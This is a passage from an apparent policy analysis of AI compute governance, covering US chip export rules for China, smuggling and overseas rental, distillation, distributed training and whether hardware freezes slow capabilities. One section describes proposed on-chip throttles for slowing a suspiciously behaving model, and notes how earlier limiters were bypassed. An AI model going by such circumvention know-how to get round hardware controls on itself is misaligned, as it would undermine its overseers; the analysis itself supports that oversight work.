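Somala wanted to ban the H20 for the opposite reason. He thought it was too good at inference, which he expected to drive AI progress through reasoning models, agents and automated research. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 but reversed the decision about three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

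### Licenses for the H200

In January 2026 the government loosened the rules much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for licenses to export chips to China if they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau now considers each application separately. The H200 is well under these limits and the MI325X is just under them, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues estimate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

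The conditions for a license are mostly about supply and customers:

- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers.
- Exports may not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Existing bans on military and some other end uses still apply. But the rule doesn't limit the size of a training run or require a buyer to choose between training and inference.

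In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published license records for AI chip sales to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and the government had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Even separating civilian buyers from military ones is evidently hard, or at least two parts of the US government disagree about it.

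If all the approved chips performed like the H200, they would nearly double the AI compute that Epoch AI counted for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. If Tencent put its share in a single cluster, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days. It could also use the chips to run chatbots or search for new drugs under the same license.

Few of the chips seem to have arrived, though. The records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Shipments were small even though Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster,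 as The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports.

Beijing had its own restrictions. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the first H200s arrived in August under Chinese import licenses, and most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia's November forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

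Congress may tighten the rules again. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress hasn't yet passed. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

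Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a security mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. Under that text, the mechanism would show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, but not what the chip was computing. After four years of revisions, the controls still sort chips by speed, memory, owner and location.

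### Better measures of what a chip is for

A chip's theoretical speed is a poor guide to how well it runs AI, and manufacturers can exploit the gap. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched for the designs that would run language models fastest within the limits on TPP, connections and performance density. Their best designs processed prompts 4 percent faster than an existing restricted chip and generated text 27 percent faster. The larger gain in text generation makes sense because those rules directly limit arithmetic but not memory speed, which text generation depends on.

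They then tried adding limits on a chip's internal design. Many possible chips have the same TPP but run a language model at very different speeds, so a regulator who knows only the TPP can't predict the speed well. With the right combination of measures, the range of speeds became up to 42.4 times narrower. If chips with the same TPP took anywhere from 10 to 52.4 milliseconds for some task, for example, a range 42.4 times narrower would be a single millisecond. (These times are invented, and 42.4 is the best case.)

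More accurate measures would let a regulator set a limit closer to what it wants to stop, with a smaller safety margin that restricts fewer other products. Ning and Wentzlaff suggest rules that would let manufacturers build fast gaming chips whose design makes them poor at AI. The current rules depend partly on whether a company markets a chip for data centers, and the company can change its marketing without changing the chip.

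Number formats might separate some science from AI in a similar way. Many physical simulations need 64-bit numbers for accuracy, while AI developers train with 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia has put most of its effort into AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of its data center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their 64-bit speed doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years. An H100 can do about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second. A chip that matched that speed but had no faster circuits for lower-precision numbers would have a TPP of 67 × 64 = 4,288, below the main limit of the 2023 rules.

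A government could allow chips for climate simulation while restricting those for AI, if a manufacturer thought the market justified a separate product. This wouldn't help biologists who train protein models, because those models need the same low-precision arithmetic as a chatbot. Chip architecture can separate AI from games and some simulations, but is much less useful for separating one AI model from another.

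### Locks and throttles

A manufacturer can sell a fast chip that slows down for a particular job, instead of selling a weaker chip. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards. It added a limiter that detected the calculation for mining Ethereum and roughly halved its speed, while games ran normally. Miners eventually found ways around the limiter.

Cryptocurrency mining should have been an easy case because every miner of a given currency performs the same published calculation, whereas AI developers write their own programs and can change them at any time.

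Nvidia also uses its driver software to stop gaming cards from exchanging data directly with each other, which would speed up training. In 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. published a modified driver that restored direct exchange on the RTX 4090, Gupta and colleagues report. Changing the software was enough because the chips already supported the feature.

A limit built into the chip's circuits would be harder to remove. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), a Princeton study published in July, proposes circuits that could slow an AI model while it is running. They are meant for cases where a model behaves suspiciously but nobody is sure that it is dangerous. Slowing the model would give people time to investigate without shutting down everything else on the chip.

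They simulated an A100 and tested the effect of cutting various resources to an eighth of their normal level, or making delays eight times as long. The two most selective changes both affected the L2 cache, a fast memory on the chip that all its cores share:

| Change | Processing a prompt | Generating text |
|---|---|---|
| An eighth of the cache | 80 percent slower | 3 percent slower |
| Eight times the cache delay | 3 percent slower | 80 percent slower |

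A chip processing a prompt uses the same data repeatedly. If its cache is too small to hold that data, the chip has to keep fetching it from main memory. But the chip has so much arithmetic to do that it can keep computing during a longer delay. A chip generating text reuses little data and has little other work to do while it waits.

An 80 percent cut in speed makes a job take five times as long. The circuits would add very little to the chip, and in the simulation the slowdown took full effect in a tiny fraction of a second. Six other programs, including scientific and graphics work, slowed much less than the language models. The one exception was a physics calculation, which suffered when the researchers restricted a different kind of on-chip memory. Turning off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program.

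These results come from simulations that didn't include training, and nobody has built such a chip. Training uses large matrix calculations similar to those in prompt processing, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too, but a chip that hindered training this way would also be slow to process users' prompts.

When a chip generates text for many hundreds of users at once, its calculations also become large enough to behave like prompt processing. The delay has less effect on the part of the model that looks back over earlier text. That part took little time in the simulations, which used conversations of at most about 4,000 tokens. An agent that has worked for hours may have to look back over far more text, so the delay would probably slow it less.

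Most importantly, the throttle distinguishes between phases of computation but doesn't distinguish between purposes, such as working on a proof and working on a break-in. Ma and Forzani leave the decision about which job to slow to a separate system, such as a trusted authority that sends the chip a signed command. Slowing a job by mistake would do less harm than a complete shutdown, but the mechanism wouldn't make such mistakes rarer.

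### Chips that can't train

Companies already market some chips for inference because they do it well, but those chips may also be able to train models. Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a chip with enough memory and suitable number formats can do either, as the H20 shows. Google's first AI chip, from 2015, was practical only for inference because it worked with 8-bit integers, which were too coarse for training. Low precision is a less reliable barrier now that developers have learned to train large models partly in 8-bit formats.

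Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that engineers would have to start developing early to support an international agreement. They also describe getting much of the same benefit from existing chips by limiting their connections. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside.

The arithmetic is promising. If each chip generates 50 tokens a second with the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, the group produces 6,400 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is about 26 kilobytes. To train one model together, several groups would have to exchange an update for each parameter at every step. With two bytes for each, this comes to a terabyte:

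- link: 1 megabyte per second, about 40 times what the text needs
- time for one update: 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

A training run needs many thousands of updates, so this would stop it unless developers found a way to send far less data.

If the limit applied in both directions, it would also hinder reinforcement learning that is split between sites. Receiving each updated copy of the model would take just as long, so the chips generating attempts would be using a badly outdated copy.

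But a group could still train a model by itself. At the usual speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in 23 days and 10^24 in about seven and a half months. The limit would also hinder harmless work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video, analyzing satellite images or running a weather service, much more than it would hinder a text chatbot.

Newer inference hardware is more specialized than the H20. The first chip from Groq, an American company, has no external memory. It keeps all its data in about 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, which makes it very fast at generating text. At one byte per parameter, holding our example model for inference would take about 2,200 of these chips. Training the model with a standard method takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 8 terabytes, which would fill 35,000 Groq chips but only 100 H100s. Training on such hardware is possible, but hardly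 anyone would choose it.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology at the end of 2025, so inference hardware like Groq's may take over more of the world's inference. A cap on general-purpose chips would then be more selective, because fewer chatbots would depend on those chips. But the inference hardware could still run a dangerous model that had already been trained.

The startup Taalas went furthest in February 2026, with a chip that has one of Meta's Llama models built into its circuits. The owner can make only small adjustments to the model, so the chip can't train a new one. A regulator could test the model once, before the factory made any chips, and know that every buyer had the same one. This is the only design discussed here that would restrict capabilities as well as training. Its drawback is that the model can't improve, and even a year-old model is now well behind the best. It might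 suit a translation device or a customer service line, but a mathematician would want a newer model.

### Machines and memory

Controls on chipmaking machines are the hardest to evade. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, ASML installs and services each one, and the Dutch government has never allowed the company to sell one to China. Congress has considered stricter controls. In July, lawmakers moved three China-focused measures into the defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports Beijing's objections. The MATCH Act, one of the bills under discussion, would push allies to restrict chipmaking equipment as strictly as the United States does.

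These controls raise the cost of making AI chips in China but haven't stopped production. Huawei planned to use older machines to make 100,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 300,000 of the weaker 910B in 2025, according to Somala. Only about 40 percent of the 910Cs came out usable. DeepSeek found that a 910C could reach 60 percent of an H100's speed at inference.

A control on chipmaking machines can't distinguish between uses, since the same factories make advanced chips for phones, hospital scanners and AI. The control's effects also last many years, so a government that changed its mind about which uses were dangerous couldn't quickly undo them.

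Limits on high-bandwidth memory would leave phones mostly unaffected and should be fairly easy to enforce. They mainly slow text generation, so they affect different AI work than limits on arithmetic do. A limit on arithmetic is therefore the better choice for stopping training while sparing chatbots, but there is reason to prefer a limit on memory if the greater worry is large numbers of agents or reinforcement learning.

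US policy currently restricts some exports and permits others, but not very consistently. China can't freely buy the best high-bandwidth memory on its own, but every H200 contains 141 gigabytes of it. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, they would supply China with about 124 million gigabytes.

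## How developers work around limits on infrastructure

Chinese developers have relied on more than the chips the US government lets them buy. In July 2026, China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Fortune (2026) reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, hadn't expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months.

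The evidence that the export controls were futile is mixed, despite the success of Moonshot's K3 model. A joint assessment by the American and British governments put K3 about six months behind US models in cyber capabilities, according to CFR, a foreign policy think tank. The White House also said that Moonshot had trained K3 with banned US chips in Thailand and with data illicitly obtained from American labs. If so, Moonshot succeeded by getting around the restrictions, and K3 is little evidence of what the company could do if it had to obey them.

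### Building somewhere else

A developer that can't get a permit in one place can apply in another and train the same model there. A $20 billion xAI project, for example, moved from Memphis to Mississippi. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* points out that a new data center can raise electricity bills across its utility's whole service region, which may include a town that turned it down.

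Leaving the United States is harder. A company would need a country with enough spare power, and the moratorium bill would let it export American chips only to a country with comparable laws. But the bill wouldn't remove chips already abroad, which American developers could rent.

A developer can avoid a town's or a state's limit on construction by building elsewhere, though moving causes some delay and requires a new grid connection. Escaping a national halt takes longer and costs more, and moving doesn't help against a worldwide limit on chip production. Large companies gain most from moving because they can negotiate with several places at once. They can do this honestly, though a company that ignores its neighbors' objections will probably find a site sooner.

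### Renting chips abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If each B200 is two and a half times as fast as an H100, the 15,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 11 weeks. Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centers in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, and many Chinese customers there have contracts for five to seven years.

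A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million TPP, the measure of chip speed in the export controls. In H100s, that comes to:

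- chips: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760
- combined speed in training: 760 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second
- time for 10^24 FLOP: about 38 days
- time for 10^26 FLOP: over ten years

The rule would therefore prevent a frontier training run at one site but allow smaller projects, including a run as large as MIRI's draft treaty would permit. It is more selective than a halt to construction, but it treats chips that run chatbots the same as chips that train models. The limit also appears to apply to a data center's Chinese customers combined, so a small biology company could lose access because a large developer rents in the same building.

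Splitting an order won't necessarily get a customer around the limit, because the rule counts data centers together if they are networked to work as a unit. Enforcement is weaker for chips already installed. Their operators must get a license by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions", a threat that matters only to those who want more American chips.

Early reports suggest that limits on computing power can slow AI developers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing power entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year, but may now have to wait until 2027.

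Unnamed people made these predictions a week after the rule took effect, and a company that wants more chips has some reason to exaggerate. Still, Moonshot would have little reason to expect such a delay if it could easily replace the missing chips with better software. The rule would slow Moonshot without stopping it, and with a year between releases, each one might be a bigger step.

The rented chips will probably stay in use. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. The new rule also requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but it exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters. It therefore shifts computing power from Chinese developers to American ones more than it reduces the total. If Congress halted data center construction in the United States, American developers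 could get around the halt by using the same Asian data centers.

Developers can get around a rule about who may own or import chips by renting them. Rules about whom cloud providers may serve can close that gap, as can the identity checks that Heim and colleagues proposed for those providers. Once such rules exist, renting mostly helps developers who hide their identity, because an exporter has to act only on what it knows.

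### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for chips that may never have reached China and for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about unseen deals. Epoch AI thinks the share of diversion that becomes public could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

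Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that would be about 1.1 million H100s, though the estimate may include chips that arrived in 2026.

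Smuggled chips can be expensive. In one case listed by Epoch AI, about 2,000 chips originally priced at roughly $50 million resold for $103 million. A company that expects large profits from its next model may be more willing to pay that much than a hospital. But some buyers are outside the AI industry. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) lists university purchases as one of three likely routes for chips into China.

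Even large numbers of chips can be hard to trace. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company, it found only about 86,000, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Inspectors had to visit buildings and count the chips because there was no way to verify their location remotely. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all the rest in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

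A location check could provide that proof. For example, a trusted server could send a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was somewhere near Malaysia and not in China.

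O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location checks would let the United States keep selling to countries that smugglers use, instead of extending export controls to them. Officials could also have chips deactivated if they turned up in a restricted country. That would be much more selective than refusing to sell to anyone in Malaysia. But the checks would need strong protection against tampering, and they would do little about chips already in China that can't report their location.

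Location checks also can't detect remote use, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is where it is supposed to be. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute, so location checks and the new rental rule would each address only part of that share.

Smuggling defeats controls on sales to particular countries, but a limit on total production would still work because smuggled chips also have to be made in a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for frontier AI chips are infeasible for now. They also expect that inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began, if every new chip could be tracked into a monitored building. The Megaspeed case shows that such tracking requires knowing more than a chip's first buyer.

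This workaround most clearly favors the least scrupulous developers. Reselling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so a buyer there may feel it has done nothing wrong. But a developer that chose to respect the American rules would still be competing with others that had more chips.

### Gathering scarce chips in one place

A government can also work around a national chip shortage by giving one developer a larger share of the country's chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's total compute matters less than whether it can concentrate enough chips in one lab to match the leading American training runs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of that total, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would use less than 4 percent of either estimate.

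This is a bad result for anyone trying to stop dangerous training while sparing other uses, because the government would protect the one large training run and the shortage would fall on hospitals, universities and ordinary companies.

CSIS expects pooling chips to fail in the long run, once a single training run needs millions of them. Chinese-made chips haven't made up the shortfall so far. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data center. Pooling therefore delays the effect of a national limit but doesn't prevent it, and it helps whichever developer the government favors, whether or not that developer is scrupulous.

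### Doing more with fewer chips

Better software lets developers get the same result with less computing. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with only a tenth of the chips needed to offer an ability could offer it about 11 months later. The delay would probably be longer, because the estimate covers the cost of running models, and part of the decline presumably comes from newer chips that a restricted developer can't buy.

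For example, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

Efficiency gains will eventually let developers get around a fixed limit, such as a FLOP threshold. They are much less useful for catching up with unrestricted rivals, who benefit from them too. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Richer companies can run more experiments to find improvements, and they can copy whatever poorer ones publish. Even scrupulous developers can gain from efficiency, since anyone is allowed to write better software.

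#### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's output, helps the follower more. It can take very little data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of what MIRI's draft would let anyone use without asking permission. One such model scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics contest, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent.

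A smaller model that scores well on a mathematics contest may still lack some of its teacher's abilities. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs across a broad range of tasks several-fold, but less than tenfold. The developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning to match the best reasoning models.

Restrictions on computing power don't affect distillation much, but the company that runs the stronger model can refuse to supply the output that distillation needs. This seems to work at least partly. The Business Times reported that increasingly effective safeguards by American companies were one reason for GLM-5.5's delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes chip rules and action against distillation as a combined threat to Chinese developers.

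Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. A developer that respects its rivals' terms of service can still distill openly published models, but one that ignores the terms can distill better ones. Distillation therefore also helps the least scrupulous developers most, as long as they aren't caught.

A lead over open-weight (downloadable) models can be short. Many of the companies that publish these models are Chinese. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, and it may be larger in practice because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

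If a restriction applied only to American developers, followers might use distillation to reach the Americans' current level within months. Going further would be harder, because distillation requires a better model to learn from. A limit that held back every leading developer would also leave followers without new models to distill, so distillation undermines a one-sided cap much more than a universal one.

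### Spreading a run over many sites

Developers can more easily meet a limit on the size of each data center if they can split one training run among several. They have already trained several frontier models, including a version of Google's Gemini, across multiple data centers (*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it predicts that companies will build bigger single sites first.

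Suppose a state allowed any data center under 20 megawatts and a company built eight of them, each with about 14,000 H100s. One site would need about seven months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Eight would need 26 days if they worked together perfectly. With methods that reduce communication between sites, dividing the work eight ways has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That would raise the time to 39 days, so the limit would add construction costs without preventing the run. To avoid this, a limit has to count connected sites together, as the federal moratorium bill does for sites under common ownership.

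Some groups go further and train models over the ordinary internet, using computers that belong to many different people. Each participant trains a copy of the model (or part of it) and sends the others a heavily compressed record of the changes. These runs have grown quickly but are still small:

| Training run | Who supplied the chips | Training FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
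| Pluralis 8B (2026) | Anyone who joined | 3 × 10^22 | 21 hours |
| INTELLECT-1 | Selected participants | 6 × 10^22 | 42 hours |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Anyone who joined | 4.8 × 10^23 | 14 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | One company | 4 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | One company | 5 × 10^26 | 40 years |

The Pluralis run described in *Agora* (2026) lasted from May 14 to June 23, 2026. About 22 H100s in one room could have done the same amount of computing in that time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its own run as the largest of this kind. The resulting model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. That is impressive for a model trained by a network of strangers, but it is years behind the frontier.

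Epoch AI found that internet-based training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. At that pace, a run could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP about a year after Covenant-72B. Epoch AI doubts that such projects will catch up with the frontier this decade, because they would have to gather an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had the largest network of this kind so far. At its peak capacity, it would have needed 100 days to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Coordination also wastes computing power, and a run with 10,000 participants might need six times as many FLOP to produce an equally good model.

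These runs already matter for MIRI's much lower limits. A run with twice the compute of Covenant-72B's would nearly reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Each Covenant-72B participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, or about 20 H100-equivalents, which is just over the 16 that MIRI would allow in an undeclared cluster.

The compression also weakens limits on the connections between chips. In the earlier example, a slow link needed 12 days to send one update of a 500-billion-parameter model. If Covenant-72B's method worked for a model that large, the update would take under four hours, and the groups would exchange updates only once every 30 training steps. To make each update take 12 days again, a regulator would have to slow the link to about half the speed the chips need to send users their answers, so the limit would also restrict chatbots.

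Distributed training gets around limits on individual buildings and makes searches for large sites less useful. It only slows down a developer whose total supply of chips is limited, because the run still needs as many chips, and usually more. Open networks don't suit a secret project, since the organizers have to recruit strangers and share the model with them. A government with many small hidden sites of its own would gain much more from distributed training, if it could get the chips.

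## Whether the limits slow capabilities more than safety research

Even a limit that no developer can evade may not make AI safer. Safety researchers use the same chips as everyone else, so a shortage could slow them as much as the people building more capable models. A limit helps if it reduces progress in capabilities by a larger share than progress in safety. It can also help if people use the extra time for work that needs few chips, such as writing laws or securing computer networks.

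Suppose a limit slows progress in capabilities to 40 percent of its usual speed. If safety research also slows to 40 percent, researchers will have done the same amount of it by the time a dangerous model arrives as they would have without the limit. If safety research slows only to 80 percent, they will have done twice as much. In both cases Congress has two and a half times as long to pass a law, because legislating doesn't depend on chips.

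Delay can also increase risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of training a stronger model, which is the same at any speed, from the risk of using a model of a given strength, which accumulates every month. Slower progress means more months at each level of strength, so in Gan's model, delay without any gain in safety knowledge makes a catastrophe slightly more likely.

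### What a freeze would leave

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much a limit on hardware would slow capabilities. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling either has the same effect. The compute used to train frontier language models grows 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If efficiency grows 3-fold, the older estimate, effective compute grows 15-fold. Freezing physical compute leaves the 3-fold growth. Logarithms show how much longer it then takes to make the same gain:

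- normal growth: log 5 + log 3 = 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 a year
- growth with compute frozen: log 3 = 0.48 a year
- share remaining: 0.48 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 41 percent

A year's progress would take about two and a half years. But newer estimates of efficiency gains are higher, which makes hardware less important. Training compute also can't grow 5-fold a year forever, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold. The table shows what share of progress would survive a freeze under different assumptions:

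| Yearly gain in efficiency | If compute would have grown 5-fold | If compute would have grown 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (older estimate) | 41% | 55% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 59% | 72% |
| 60-fold (MIRI's higher estimate) | 72% | 82% |

A halt to construction wouldn't immediately stop training runs from growing, either, because developers could use chips they already have. New Carlisle's chips, working as one cluster for 100 days, could complete a run nearly five times the size of Grok 4's.

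### Whether software can progress without more chips

The table assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate during a freeze. It might not, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which compute for experiments is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress:

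- yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means extra compute helps more, and a larger β means new ideas more quickly become harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually does too, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of capabilities.

When E stops growing, A still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year. This example uses β = 1, only to keep the arithmetic simple, and assumes efficiency had been tripling every year. After a freeze, efficiency would reach 2.1 times its starting level in one year and 3.2 times in two, instead of 3 and 9 times. Overall progress in those two years would be about 21 percent of normal, half of what the simple model gives.

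Whitfill and colleagues measured capability by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. This length rose fairly regularly with training compute in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. That supports the part of their theory about training, but it doesn't test whether efficiency depends on experiments. They also applied the theory to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

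Their model leaves out recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how it could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of hardware. If that happened, limits on hardware might not prevent dangerous capabilities from arriving suddenly.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that falls between these views. In the formula, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work by AI. Ten times as much labor on the same chips would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, which could more than cancel the effect of a freeze. But AI labor also needs chips, so a developer without new ones would have to divert chips from serving customers or running experiments,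 or make its agents more efficient.

The recent acceleration at Anthropic is the best real-world evidence, but it is ambiguous. METR estimates that the company is progressing twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Tadepalli thinks AI's share is under half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its faster researchers more compute. If so, a limit on research compute would slow the company more than METR's 80 percent figure suggests.

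Older data are inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied four AI companies and found that labor could replace compute fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but not in the other, which accounted for how large frontier experiments have become. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought expects a shortage of compute to matter only in the late stages of such an explosion.

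A freeze might also reduce the gains from algorithms that work best in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that training runs grow too little in that time to inflate the results much.

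Scarcity could instead push researchers to look harder for ways to use less computing power. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, predicted in an older report that work on efficiency would increase if the growth of computing power slowed, but would probably not make up the whole loss. That still seems the best guess for a freeze on hardware. A freeze would slow progress in capabilities substantially, perhaps by half, unless AI can do most of the research without many more experiments.

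### When the pause ends

A common objection to pausing is that it creates a *compute overhang*, meaning computing power, or unused ways to exploit it, that developers can put to work all at once when the pause ends. Suppose governments cap training for two years while factories keep making chips. If the number of available chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases about 6-fold over the pause. If efficiency also improves 9-fold, the first training run after the pause could use 56 times as much effective compute as the last one before it.

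This objection is strong against a cap on training alone, but much weaker against a halt that also covers construction and chip factories, because no stock of unused chips builds up. Better algorithms still accumulate, but by the same arithmetic the jump is at most 9-fold, or about 3-fold if research slows as Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts. Companies would also have little reason to keep buying chips they couldn't use.

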